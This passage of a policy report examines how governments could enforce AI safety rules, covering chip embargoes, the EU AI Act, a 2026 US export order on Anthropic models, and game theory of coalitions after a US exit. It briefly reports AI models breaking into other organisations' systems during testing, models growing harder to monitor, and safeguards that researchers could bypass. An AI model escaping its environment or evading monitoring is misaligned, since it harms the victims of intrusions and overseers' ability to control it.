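Japan tried something similar on a small scale in July 2019, when it tightened export licensing for three chip materials sold to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour. South Korean chip makers kept their factories running by drawing on their stocks, buying from other countries and helping domestic suppliers expand. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. EUV machines would be much harder to replace than those materials, because only ASML makes them.

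### How much a cut-off would slow development

A country that lost its supply of new chips would keep the ones it had, and the United States has most of the world's AI compute. Belfield still thinks the threat of a cutoff is strong, because advanced chips are hard to stockpile. Each new generation soon makes the last one uncompetitive, so a company that cannot keep buying falls behind those that can.

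The growth rates given earlier allow a rough estimate of the effect. Training compute grows fivefold each year and methods improve threefold to tenfold, for a combined gain of 15-fold to 50-fold. If compute stopped growing and methods kept improving at the same rate, the yearly gain would fall to between threefold and tenfold. Measured in doublings per year, that is about 40 to 60 per cent of the earlier pace.

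The real slowdown could be larger, because researchers need chips to test new methods. It could also be smaller for a year or two if companies moved chips from serving customers to training. Either way, a complete cut-off would slow American development but not end it, and no group of governments has come close to imposing one.

China's experience with export controls is the best evidence available. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell China an EUV machine, and in 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments added controls on some less advanced equipment, on top of the American restrictions on AI chips. Chinese developers are still only months behind, partly because they learn from American models. The restrictions have probably held them back, but China has also built up its own chip industry, and the allies now have less left to withhold.

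### Why the suppliers are unlikely to act against Washington

The allies imposed those controls on China with American encouragement. American law makes it harder to use the same means against the United States. Under its foreign direct product rules, the United States claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology, including some chip-making equipment, according to Brookings. In 2020 Washington used such a rule to stop TSMC from making advanced chips for the Chinese company Huawei.

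The rules let Washington block a foreign sale but not order one, so it could not use them to make ASML ship a machine to Texas. It could, however, forbid ASML from supplying factories elsewhere, stop TSMC from making chips for a European frontier project, and withhold the American parts that ASML needs. A dispute could therefore leave both sides without new machines, and the side that started with fewer chips would feel the shortage first.

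The suppliers also depend on the United States for their defence. Japan and South Korea have defence treaties with the United States and host roughly 80,000 American troops between them. The Netherlands belongs to NATO. Taiwan has no such treaty, but it relies on American weapons and on the possibility of American help against a Chinese invasion. Taiwan has the most to lose by hurting American developers, although it could do so faster than the other suppliers.

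Brookings expects Washington to react even to a cautious joint effort by middle powers aimed only at reducing their dependence. Washington might attach conditions to licences for advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, or use security relationships to discourage members. It might also use Section 232, a law that lets the president tax imports on national security grounds and already covers semiconductors.

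Many of the suppliers have also joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. Its 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter, which Brookings discusses. Under the draft, a country could not combine membership of Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording would also cover a coalition that used chips to enforce safety rules on the United States. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

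China has shown that a supplier can sometimes make the United States back down. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets, motors and chip-making equipment. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend several measures, including an American rule that had extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China had a near-monopoly and did not need American protection. The Netherlands also has a monopoly, but it depends for its security on the United States, the country it would be pressuring.

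Brookings advises middle powers to make mutual dependence in the supply chain visible, so that each side has a reason for restraint. It advises against using their place in the chain as a weapon at all, since that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. This is sensible advice for protecting access to technology, but it gives up most of the leverage that a safety coalition would need.

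### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes making access to chips a standing reward for regulation, rather than leaving governments to improvise a penalty during a crisis. The proposal is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes nuclear exports conditional on inspections.

Under the Secure Chips Agreement, a new International AI Agency would set safety standards for frontier training and check whether each state enforced them. Members would not sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a state that failed the check, and could resume sales once it complied. Belfield would build this up in four phases:

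1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and a registry records its owner. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin.
2. Suppliers keep a record of who is responsible for each chip, and auditors make random checks to catch smuggling.
3. Manufacturers build in security features, such as proof of a chip's location.
4. Members withhold advanced chips from states outside the agency's system.

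The controls would cover only a tiny part of the chip market. Belfield cites an estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips is an advanced AI chip. The agreement would also need few founding members, because the companies that matter are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

Belfield acknowledges three drawbacks. Controls encourage smuggling, more efficient training methods and rival chip industries. They divide states into those allowed to have the technology and those that are not, which countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent. China might also see the agreement as hostile, although, unlike the present controls, it would offer China a way to regain access.

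Belfield designed the scheme in 2024 on the assumption that the United States would lead it. He attributes the suppliers' support for the existing controls partly to their wish to stay close to Washington. If the United States refused to join, that motive would work against the agreement, and TSMC would have to deny American companies chips that Nvidia had designed. The scheme is well suited to restraining a country that buys all its chips and wants to become a "compute haven" with lax rules, but much less suited to restraining the state that designs them.

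### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU has gone further than any other group of middle powers, because its AI Act already binds frontier developers and carries fines. The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever it is based, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*. Companies outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative there.

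Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

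These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the escalating powers of the Commission's AI Office. The office can first demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can ask the provider to comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may also accept a company's promises to fix a problem and make them binding.

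The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies whether a company breaks the substantive rules, gives misleading information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a request to withdraw a model. The power to recall a model therefore depends partly on the fine, and a company with no assets or customers in Europe could ignore both.

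### The first enforcement steps

Before August the Commission had to wait for invitations. When OpenAI offered access to its model GPT-5.5 Cyber, a spokesperson welcomed the offer, and The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* drew attention to how much regulators depended on such gestures. The Commission has since moved up the first rung of the ladder:

- **2 August 2026.** The AI Office gained its powers. It also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).
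- **24 August.** The office sent its first formal requests for information, a date given by Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They became public five days later. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set on safety and security, and another to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients.
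- **September.** The Commission was building its own secure test environments for the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).
- **October.** It asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and whether any of the victims were in the EU.
- **November.** It asked both companies how they had since changed their safety practices. It also wanted to know about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, records. The Commission had their replies by 24 November.
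- **December.** The Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, to open that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially it was still assessing the replies.

It had fined nobody under these rules by early December. A group of campaigners and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, has asked EU leaders to support every enforcement step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. In their letter, which Uuk summarises, they point out that the most demanding duties still depend on the companies' own declarations.

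Checking those declarations requires staff, and only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain to have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The EU's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, suggests how long a case might take. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023, within months of gaining its powers, and fined it €120 million two years later. At that speed, a case opened against OpenAI in January 2027 would end in early 2029, when the models in question would be long out of date. The Commission could act sooner by asking for safety measures during the case.

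### What a fine would cost

The maximum fine of 3 per cent of annual turnover equals about eleven days' sales. On Anthropic's reported 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, it would be about $138 million, which is 138 times California's maximum for a single violation but only an eighth of the estimated $1.1 billion cost of a leading training run in 2026. The Commission uses turnover from the financial year before its decision, so a later fine could be much larger if revenue grows. Each additional $10 billion in revenue raises the maximum by $300 million.

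Christoph puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, above €9 billion. The biggest American technology companies together spend that much on data centres and other investments in less than a week. A developer that expected safety measures to delay its next model by six months might decide it was cheaper to pay the fine. Companies rarely receive the maximum, and they can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

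Losing the European market would cost a company more than a fine. The EU accounts for about 18 per cent of world output, and a company that earned that share of its revenue there would lose six times the maximum fine if it were excluded for a year. But European businesses would lose the model too, and would quickly complain to the Commission. A brief, targeted restriction on one model therefore seems more plausible than a long ban on a leading developer.

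### Why a sales ban stops at the laboratory

The EU AI Act governs what companies sell or put into use in the EU. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, as well as systems used exclusively for defence or national security. If a developer trained a model in Texas, used it to design a more capable successor and sold neither in Europe, a European sales ban would not take away its chips or stop its experiments.

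Such internal use is common. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 inside the company for six months before releasing it. He considers it an open question how far the Act covers models used internally before release. The Act's exemption for research supports narrower coverage. The Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models supports broader coverage, because it lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk.

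The planned cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could settle whether the EU can use a company's commercial presence to influence how it runs its laboratory at home. The incidents happened during testing, but both companies sell systemic-risk models in Europe and must assess the risks that arise from developing them. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment despite the research exemption. Even a ruling for the EU would not help against a developer with no business in Europe, or against an open model that Europeans had already downloaded.

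### The American order of June 2026

While European regulators were preparing to use their new powers, the US government quickly used its own. On 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed a letter ordering Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been on general sale for three days.

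According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, another American company had warned officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards on two of Anthropic's models. Anyone who did so could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

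LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic objected, saying the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness and that this did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. Days earlier, Anthropic had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. The Pentagon's chief information officer replied that some things mattered more than revenue.

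On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5. Around the same time, Anthropic announced that the government had approved the model for a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

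Export controls had previously covered chips, software and, more recently, model weights, but according to Mondaq, the department had never treated access to a model as an export. Officials relied on both a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies and a rule against helping the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Nobody tested this reasoning in court before the order ended.

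The episode was a warning to allied countries. The order made no exception for them, and the first relief Anthropic announced went to American organisations. A European bank using Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in its systems would have lost access overnight, through a decision its government had no part in. Anthropic has offered the model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, so a similar order could also interrupt the work of European officials.

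The dependence was limited, though, because Anthropic's other models stayed available, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), and customers could turn to other developers. The order also hurt an American company and its American users. A wider ban covering every leading developer would do far more damage abroad, but the developers would lose much of the foreign revenue that helps pay for their next models.

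The US order took effect within hours, while the EU took almost four weeks after gaining its powers to confirm publicly that it had sent its first questions. If the United States left a safety agreement, the remaining members would be trying to put pressure on the government that enforces fastest.

### How Washington has answered European rules

The Trump administration treats European technology law as a trade barrier. In August 2025 Trump threatened countries that had digital taxes or regulations with additional tariffs and restrictions on exports of American chips. The threat to restrict chips matters most for AI, because a country would need them to keep its own frontier project running.

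Some governments have given way to American pressure. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax within days. *Capability club*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the United States used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain, one of its closest allies.

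The EU has been harder to pressure. After the Commission fined X in December 2025, the US trade representative threatened restrictions on European service companies and named SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral among possible targets. The State Department then barred several Europeans from entering the US, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who helped write the platform law. The Commission kept enforcing its rules, fining Google a total of €890 million in July 2026 under a separate law, the Digital Markets Act. In September, Google changed how it displays search results, according to etailment.

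These cases suggest that the EU can withstand threats that a smaller country cannot. But they concerned search engines and social networks, where Washington had less to withhold. A case against OpenAI or Anthropic would involve AI, which Trump regards as a contest for national supremacy, and Bloomberg expects such a case to increase tensions.

Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in November 2026, which could ease the pressure. Uuk reports that the EU has since renewed its push for global AI rules. Congress can pass laws and withhold money, but the president will still control most of the export restrictions and tariffs that he has used as threats.

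### The resource gap

A government's willingness to face retaliation depends on how well it could manage without American technology. ECFR estimates that the United States and China host around 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity. In 2024 the two countries released 73 leading AI models, compared with 13 from the rest of the world.

Spending is widening the gap. Brookings expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure. In July the EU invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories". It is offering as much as €10 billion in public money and hopes to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. That €30 billion, spread over several years, is about 5 per cent of what the five companies are expected to invest in 2026.

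Much of the new computing capacity outside the United States would also run on American chips. Noetra, a Japanese project to develop AI for robots and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors. The EU's gigafactories will probably depend on American chips too. These projects give their owners more computing power, but the US government could still delay their expansion.

Brookings recommends that middle powers buy chips together, hold strategic stocks and keep open models ready as a fallback. Open models could fill the gap quickly, since the best are only months behind the best closed ones. A country that prepared this way could probably maintain ordinary business use after an American cut-off. It would be worse off in cybersecurity, where a few months' gap between an attacker's model and a defender's can matter a great deal.

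Many middle powers would rather avoid this confrontation. ECFR finds that most of them currently put innovation before regulation, citing Japan's AI law and India's light rules. The proposed middle-power agreement could hardly work without India.

### Possible enforcers compared

The speeds below are estimates, except for the American order of June 2026 and the steps the EU has already taken.

| Enforcer | Instrument | Target | Speed | Likely retaliation |
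|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Fines and withdrawal of models from the market | Companies that sell in the EU | Weeks for information requests, perhaps two years for a fine | Tariffs, restrictions on European companies, loss of American models or chips |
| Taiwan | Refusal to supply advanced chips | American developers | Weeks to a few months | Reduced American military support |
| Japan and South Korea | Limits on materials, machines and memory | Chip factories and the developers they supply | A few months | Tariffs and pressure through defence alliances |
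| Netherlands | Refusal of lithography machines, parts and servicing | Chip makers in the United States or China | Months for parts, a year or more for machines | Loss of American components, pressure within NATO, Chinese limits on raw materials |
| Middle-power coalition | Joint embargo and import restrictions | Any non-member | Years, because it does not yet exist | Threats against one member at a time |
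| Secure Chips Agreement | Refusal of new chips to states without approved rules | States that import their chips | Years to set up | Smuggling and new chip industries; American opposition if Washington stays out |
| China | Export controls on rare earths | Foreign manufacturers, including chip makers | Weeks to months | Tighter American controls on chips and software |
| United States | Export controls on models and chips | Its own companies, China, or dependent allies | Hours for models, months or years for chips | Chinese limits on rare earths; court challenges by American companies |

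## Whether an agreement survives the exit of its strongest member

Trade penalties and chip embargoes work only while the governments that impose them keep cooperating. If the United States left an AI safety agreement, every other member would have to decide whether to keep following rules that its strongest competitor had dropped. Economists have studied this kind of choice mainly for pollution, where each country benefits when others pollute less and no world government can force any of them to do so.

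### Agreements without an enforcer

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked what countries can achieve when no third party can hold them to their promises. Under those conditions, an agreement lasts only if no member would do better by leaving. If one country leaves, the remaining members can punish it by cutting back their own efforts, which takes away part of its benefit. But cutting back also hurts the members who do it, as *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* notes in applying the theory to infectious disease.

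Barrett tried two models. One determines the number of members, the terms and the behaviour of outsiders together. In the other, countries face the same choice repeatedly and can punish past defections, but only with punishments they would not later prefer to call off. In both, agreements do little better than countries acting separately when many countries share the resource. According to *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade*, stable agreements in the basic version of this theory have no more than three members.

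In an invented example, ten equal states consider a safety rule. Complying places a burden of 4.5 on a state and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. No state would comply alone, because it would lose 3.5 overall. If all ten comply, each receives 10 in benefits and ends up with 5.5 after its burden. But a state that then leaves avoids the burden of 4.5 and loses only the benefit of 1 from its own compliance, so it ends up with 9 instead of 5.5.

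| Members | Result for each member | Result for a member that leaves | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 9 | Leave |
| 6 | 1.5 | 5 | Leave |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | Stay |

A coalition needs at least five members to gain from complying, because each act of compliance costs 4.5 and brings five members a total benefit of 5. If one of the five leaves, the other four no longer gain from complying and stop, so the leaver loses too. Without penalties, only this coalition of five is stable, and it achieves half of what a coalition of ten could.

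### Penalties on outsiders

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed using tariffs to change this calculation. Members of his club would keep the domestic price of carbon emissions above an agreed minimum and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and simulated four carbon prices, with tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. For each combination of price and tariff, he looked for a set of members that no group of regions would want to change by joining or leaving together.

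| Carbon price per ton | Tariff on non-members | Regions that join, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 0% | None |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 2% or more | All |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with shifting membership |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with shifting membership |

In Nordhaus's model, with a carbon price of $25 and the other rich countries in the agreement, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off staying out if there were no tariff on non-members. A 4 per cent tariff would make it $44.1 billion a year better off joining. Nordhaus also started the model with the countries that had accepted binding limits under the Kyoto Protocol, which had no such penalty, and that group collapsed in every run.

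In the ten-state example, a member that leaves gains 3.5, because it avoids a cost of 4.5 and gives up a benefit of 1. A penalty of 3.5 on outsiders cancels that gain, and a slightly higher one keeps all ten states in the agreement.

Three features of Nordhaus's model limit what it implies for AI. First, as the carbon price rises, joining quickly becomes more expensive while the tariff penalty for staying out remains the same, so few regions join at $100. Similarly, a modest penalty might persuade a state to report AI incidents but would be unlikely to persuade it to stop training its best models. Second, Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and he wanted new trade law to forbid it, but the US government has already threatened tariffs and chip restrictions over much milder rules. Third, countries usually gain a little from small tariffs, so members lose nothing by punishing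 outsiders, whereas a European ban on an American model would also hurt Europe.

Sakamoto and Traeger (2022), in *Self-enforcing stable sets*, show that voluntary coalitions can still be efficient if countries think several moves ahead. In the example, a state that leaves the group of ten expects to end up with 9. If it foresaw that others would follow until only five remained, it would expect 5, less than the 5.5 it gets by staying. That reasoning fails for a government that thinks it will win the AI race before the others can react.

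### When one member matters more

Suppose one of the ten is instead a dominant state, whose compliance gives every state a benefit of 5 and costs the dominant state 12. If everyone complies, each state receives 14. The dominant state nets only 2 after its costs, but would get 9 if it left and the others kept complying. Keeping it in therefore takes a penalty of 7, twice the penalty needed for an ordinary member. If it leaves, the benefit to each state falls from 14 to 9. The net benefit to each of the other nine falls from 9.5 to 4.5, which is still better than no agreement.

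Although the nine still gain from the agreement, they may not be able to keep each other in it. Suppose a small state outside the agreement loses 5 in trade, including 2 from losing access to the dominant state's market. Once the dominant state has left, the penalty falls to 3, less than the 3.5 that a small state saves by leaving. Members would then leave until only five remained.

The nine could instead pay the dominant state to stay. It would need 7, or less than 0.8 from each of them, and each would keep a benefit of 5. However, each would prefer the others to pay. Nordhaus left such payments out of his model because they tend to destabilize coalitions. For example, if three regions share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can propose to take 110 each and leave the third with 80.

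### Agreements that continued without the United States

The United States gave notice in November 2019 that it would leave the Paris Agreement, was out from November 2020 to February 2021, and left again in January 2026. Pomerleau, in *Potential challenges to a climate club*, notes that the first exit carried no penalty because the agreement is voluntary. No other country followed, and the members finished most of the detailed rules in 2018, while the United States was preparing to leave. Heinkelmann-Wild (2021), in *After Exit*, a study of American withdrawals, cites Paris as an agreement that deepened afterwards.

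The Paris Agreement survived the first US exit, but the losses were large. The United States produces about an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide, and its exit ended federal support for the country's target. The government also left unpaid $2 billion of the $3 billion it had promised to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries. The other members found it easy to stay because each sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The agreement's survival is therefore weak evidence that one capping a country's most valuable industry would survive.

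The Trans-Pacific Partnership was a trade agreement that 12 countries signed in February 2016. Donald Trump withdrew the United States in January 2017, before it took effect. The agreement could not take effect without the United States, because countries with 85 per cent of the group's output had to ratify it and the United States alone accounted for about 60 per cent. The other 11, led by Japan, signed a successor in March 2018. They dropped the output test, required only six ratifications, and suspended 22 provisions, many of them protections the United States had wanted for drug companies and other owners of intellectual property. The successor took effect at the end of 2018, and Britain joined in 2024.

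The members lost easier access to the American market, which had been the main attraction for several of them. They still gained from trading more freely with one another, and each could start without any change in American policy. The members could also restore the 22 provisions if the United States came back, because they had suspended them instead of deleting them.

### Agreements that broke down

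The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 limited Iran's nuclear work and let inspectors verify the limits. In return, the United States, the EU and the UN lifted sanctions. The United States withdrew in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of five sets of security agreements, records that the IAEA found Iran still complying at first. Iran began to break the limits a year later, as the American sanctions tightened.

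Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China all wanted to keep the Iran nuclear deal after the United States withdrew in 2018. The EU forbade its companies to obey the American sanctions, and in January 2019 the three European governments set up a payment channel called INSTEX to let trade continue without moving money between Europe and Iran. A European company buying Iranian goods would pay a European company that was selling to Iran, and a partner body in Iran would match payments there. But large companies had far more business in the United States than in Iran and would not risk losing it. INSTEX completed one transaction, for medical goods in 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023.

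When the United States left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the remaining parties were united and included four of the five permanent members of the Security Council. They still could not deliver what they had promised Iran, because US sanctions could penalise their own companies for doing business there. By 2021 Iran had cut back inspectors' access and was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, compared with the deal's limit of 3.67 per cent and the roughly 90 per cent needed for a weapon. In 2025 Britain, France and Germany gave up on the deal and started the process that restored UN sanctions that September.

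The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Each side worried that it would have to build more missiles if the other could shoot them down. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001 so that the United States could build defences against states such as North Korea. The United States left six months later, and with only one party remaining, the treaty ended. Russia called the decision a mistake and, the day after the withdrawal took effect, abandoned START II, an agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads.

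The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty did less immediate damage than many critics had feared. The United States and Russia signed a new limit on deployed warheads in May 2002, during the notice period, and another in 2010. But in March 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new Russian weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and described them as a reply to the withdrawal. Relations had worsened for many other reasons by then, so the withdrawal explains only part of this. The 2010 agreement, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

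### Members that stay and stop cooperating

A strong member can also disable an institution without leaving it. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, needed three judges for each case, and every appointment required the agreement of all members. The United States complained that the judges were exceeding their powers and blocked every new appointment. In December 2019 the body fell below three judges and stopped hearing new appeals.

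In 2020 the EU and other members, including China, Canada and Brazil, agreed as a substitute to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators, who follow nearly the same procedure. Japan and Britain joined later, and the arbitrators decided their first appeal in December 2022. More than 50 of the organisation's 166 members now take part, counting each EU country separately, but the United States, India and Indonesia do not. When one of them loses a case, it can still appeal to the body that has no judges, which leaves the ruling without legal force.

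Wasil and colleagues describe a similar problem in the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate their export controls on weapons and sensitive technology. Its members decide by consensus, and other governments have accused Russia of blocking updates to the control lists. The United States and several allies have since adopted matching controls on items such as quantum computers under their own laws. This preserved the controls without the common list that had given companies in all the member countries the same rules.

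Members can act more easily against a state that has no veto. Syria used chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention and did not comply with its inspections. In 2021 members voted to suspend some of Syria's rights, including its vote. The council in Scher and colleagues' AI draft would be closer to Wassenaar, because the United States and China would each have a veto.

### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

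North Korea was never a strong member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its exit shows what a single defector can do. It announced its withdrawal in January 2003. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but this made little practical difference. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006 and five more by 2017. The other members responded with six-country talks and, after the first test, Security Council sanctions.

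In the two decades after North Korea announced its withdrawal, no other country left the treaty. The treaty survived, although it did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. The damage stayed limited partly because the United States promises to protect South Korea and Japan, which could both build nuclear weapons and have had good reason to consider it. That promise is not part of the treaty, but it kept both countries in it. If the United States withdrew its protection, the treaty might be in more danger than it was when North Korea left.

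### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and were destroying the ozone layer. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries negotiated it in 1987 and every UN member later ratified it. Developed countries stopped using CFCs by 1995, and the rest of the world by 2010.

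The Montreal Protocol forbade trade in CFCs, and in many products containing them, with countries that had not joined, so a manufacturer could not move to a non-member and go on selling to members. *Earth stewardship* explains that this threat helped make joining the better choice for an outsider once most countries had joined, so governments no longer had to fear that others would profit from staying out.

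The threat was effective partly because joining was cheap. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points to the availability of reasonable substitutes for CFCs and to calculations that most countries would gain more than they paid. Some influential countries would have gained even by acting alone. In the ten-state example, this corresponds to a compliance cost below 1 instead of 4.5. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza et al., 2024) also credits the protocol's attention to equity. Poorer countries had more time to comply and, from 1990, a fund that helped them pay. China and India both joined soon after the fund was created.

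The Montreal Protocol is better evidence of how an agreement attracts members than of whether it can survive losing one. The United States, a leading producer of CFCs, pressed for the agreement and has never left. Nobody knows whether the protocol's trade limits would have kept the other members together if the United States had opposed it.

### Studies of withdrawal from international organisations

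The famous cases might be unusual. The policy brief *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, and finds no recent increase. Governments carry out only about one in ten of their threats to leave. Those that do leave often want different things from the other members, or are losing power and hope to bargain while they still can. About half later return.

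Countries are not more likely to leave organisations with strong enforcement, a finding that should encourage anyone designing an AI institution. However, such organisations may attract only members that already accept the rules, so the finding does not prove that a government could add tough penalties without losing members.

Most exits do not lead to others, but the departure of an economically or politically powerful state makes further exits more likely. After Britain left the United Nations Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight countries followed by 2017, among them France, Belgium and Denmark. Some of them may have left because they already shared Britain's doubts, rather than because Britain left. When Canada announced in 2011 that it was leaving the Kyoto Protocol, its environment minister argued that the protocol could not work because it did not cover the United States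 and China, the two largest emitters.

The absence of a powerful state can also make agreement easier. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that governments might not have concluded their recent pandemic treaty if the United States, which was leaving the World Health Organization, had still been part of the negotiations. But the treaty covers fewer countries as a result, and the organisation has lost American money and expertise.

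*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014. It counted an organisation as dead if it had fewer than three members, held no full meeting for ten years or closed its headquarters, and 136 met this definition. It then estimated how withdrawals changed the risk of death in the following year, allowing for factors such as an organisation's size, region and purpose.

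- An average withdrawal made no clear difference, and neither did the number of members leaving at once.
- The exit of a founding member raised the risk about fivefold. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent range from about 1.4 to 20 times.
- The exit of an economically powerful member went with a lower risk. Of the 51 organisations that experienced one, five died.

The last result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the study counts a member as economically powerful if it is among the top three, or the top fifth, of an organisation's members by output, so many of these states were far from dominant. Both special results also lose statistical significance when withdrawals are dated from the day they took effect instead of the day the government announced them. Organisations did worse when the departed member stayed away. The United States left 12 organisations between 1919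 and 2011, and although none of them ceased to exist, it rejoined six.

An organisation can also survive in a weaker form. UNIDO lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left in 1996. It cut staff and reorganised, Britain and Germany decided to stay, and Denmark and Switzerland gave more. This is counted as a survival in the figures, but Britain left 16 years later and other members followed.

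Several of the organisations that did not survive had tried to restrain production, as an agreement to slow AI would. The International Tin Council supported the price of tin. The United States and Brazil did not sign its renewed treaty in 1982, and by 1985 the council could no longer stop the price from falling, as producers outside it oversupplied the market and new technology reduced demand. It ended in 1990. The International Bauxite Association, a group of countries that mined the ore for aluminium, broke up in the 1990s after losing Australia, which produced 30 per cent of the world's supply. If the remaining members had restrained production, Australia would have been free to take the sales they lost.

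### Which features would carry over to AI

Trade among the 11 Pacific countries was worth having without the United States, whereas Iran had little reason to comply once American sanctions returned. AI rules also differ in how much they depend on one member. Members that share testing methods and incident reports keep much of the benefit when one leaves, provided they can still examine its models. A limit on the size of training runs loses far more. If its benefit depended on how much compute it covered, an American exit would remove about three-quarters of it, based on Abecassis and colleagues' figures, compared with 5 of 14 units in the example. A coalition without either the United States or China would cover about a tenth of compute.

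Much also depends on how the departing state treats the members that stay. The United States used sanctions to stop European companies from trading with Iran, but made no comparable effort to break up the Pacific trade agreement. An AI coalition would be more exposed to American pressure than the Pacific countries were, since its members rely on American chips and models. It might well survive if the United States ignored it, but would be much less likely to if the United States punished countries for staying.

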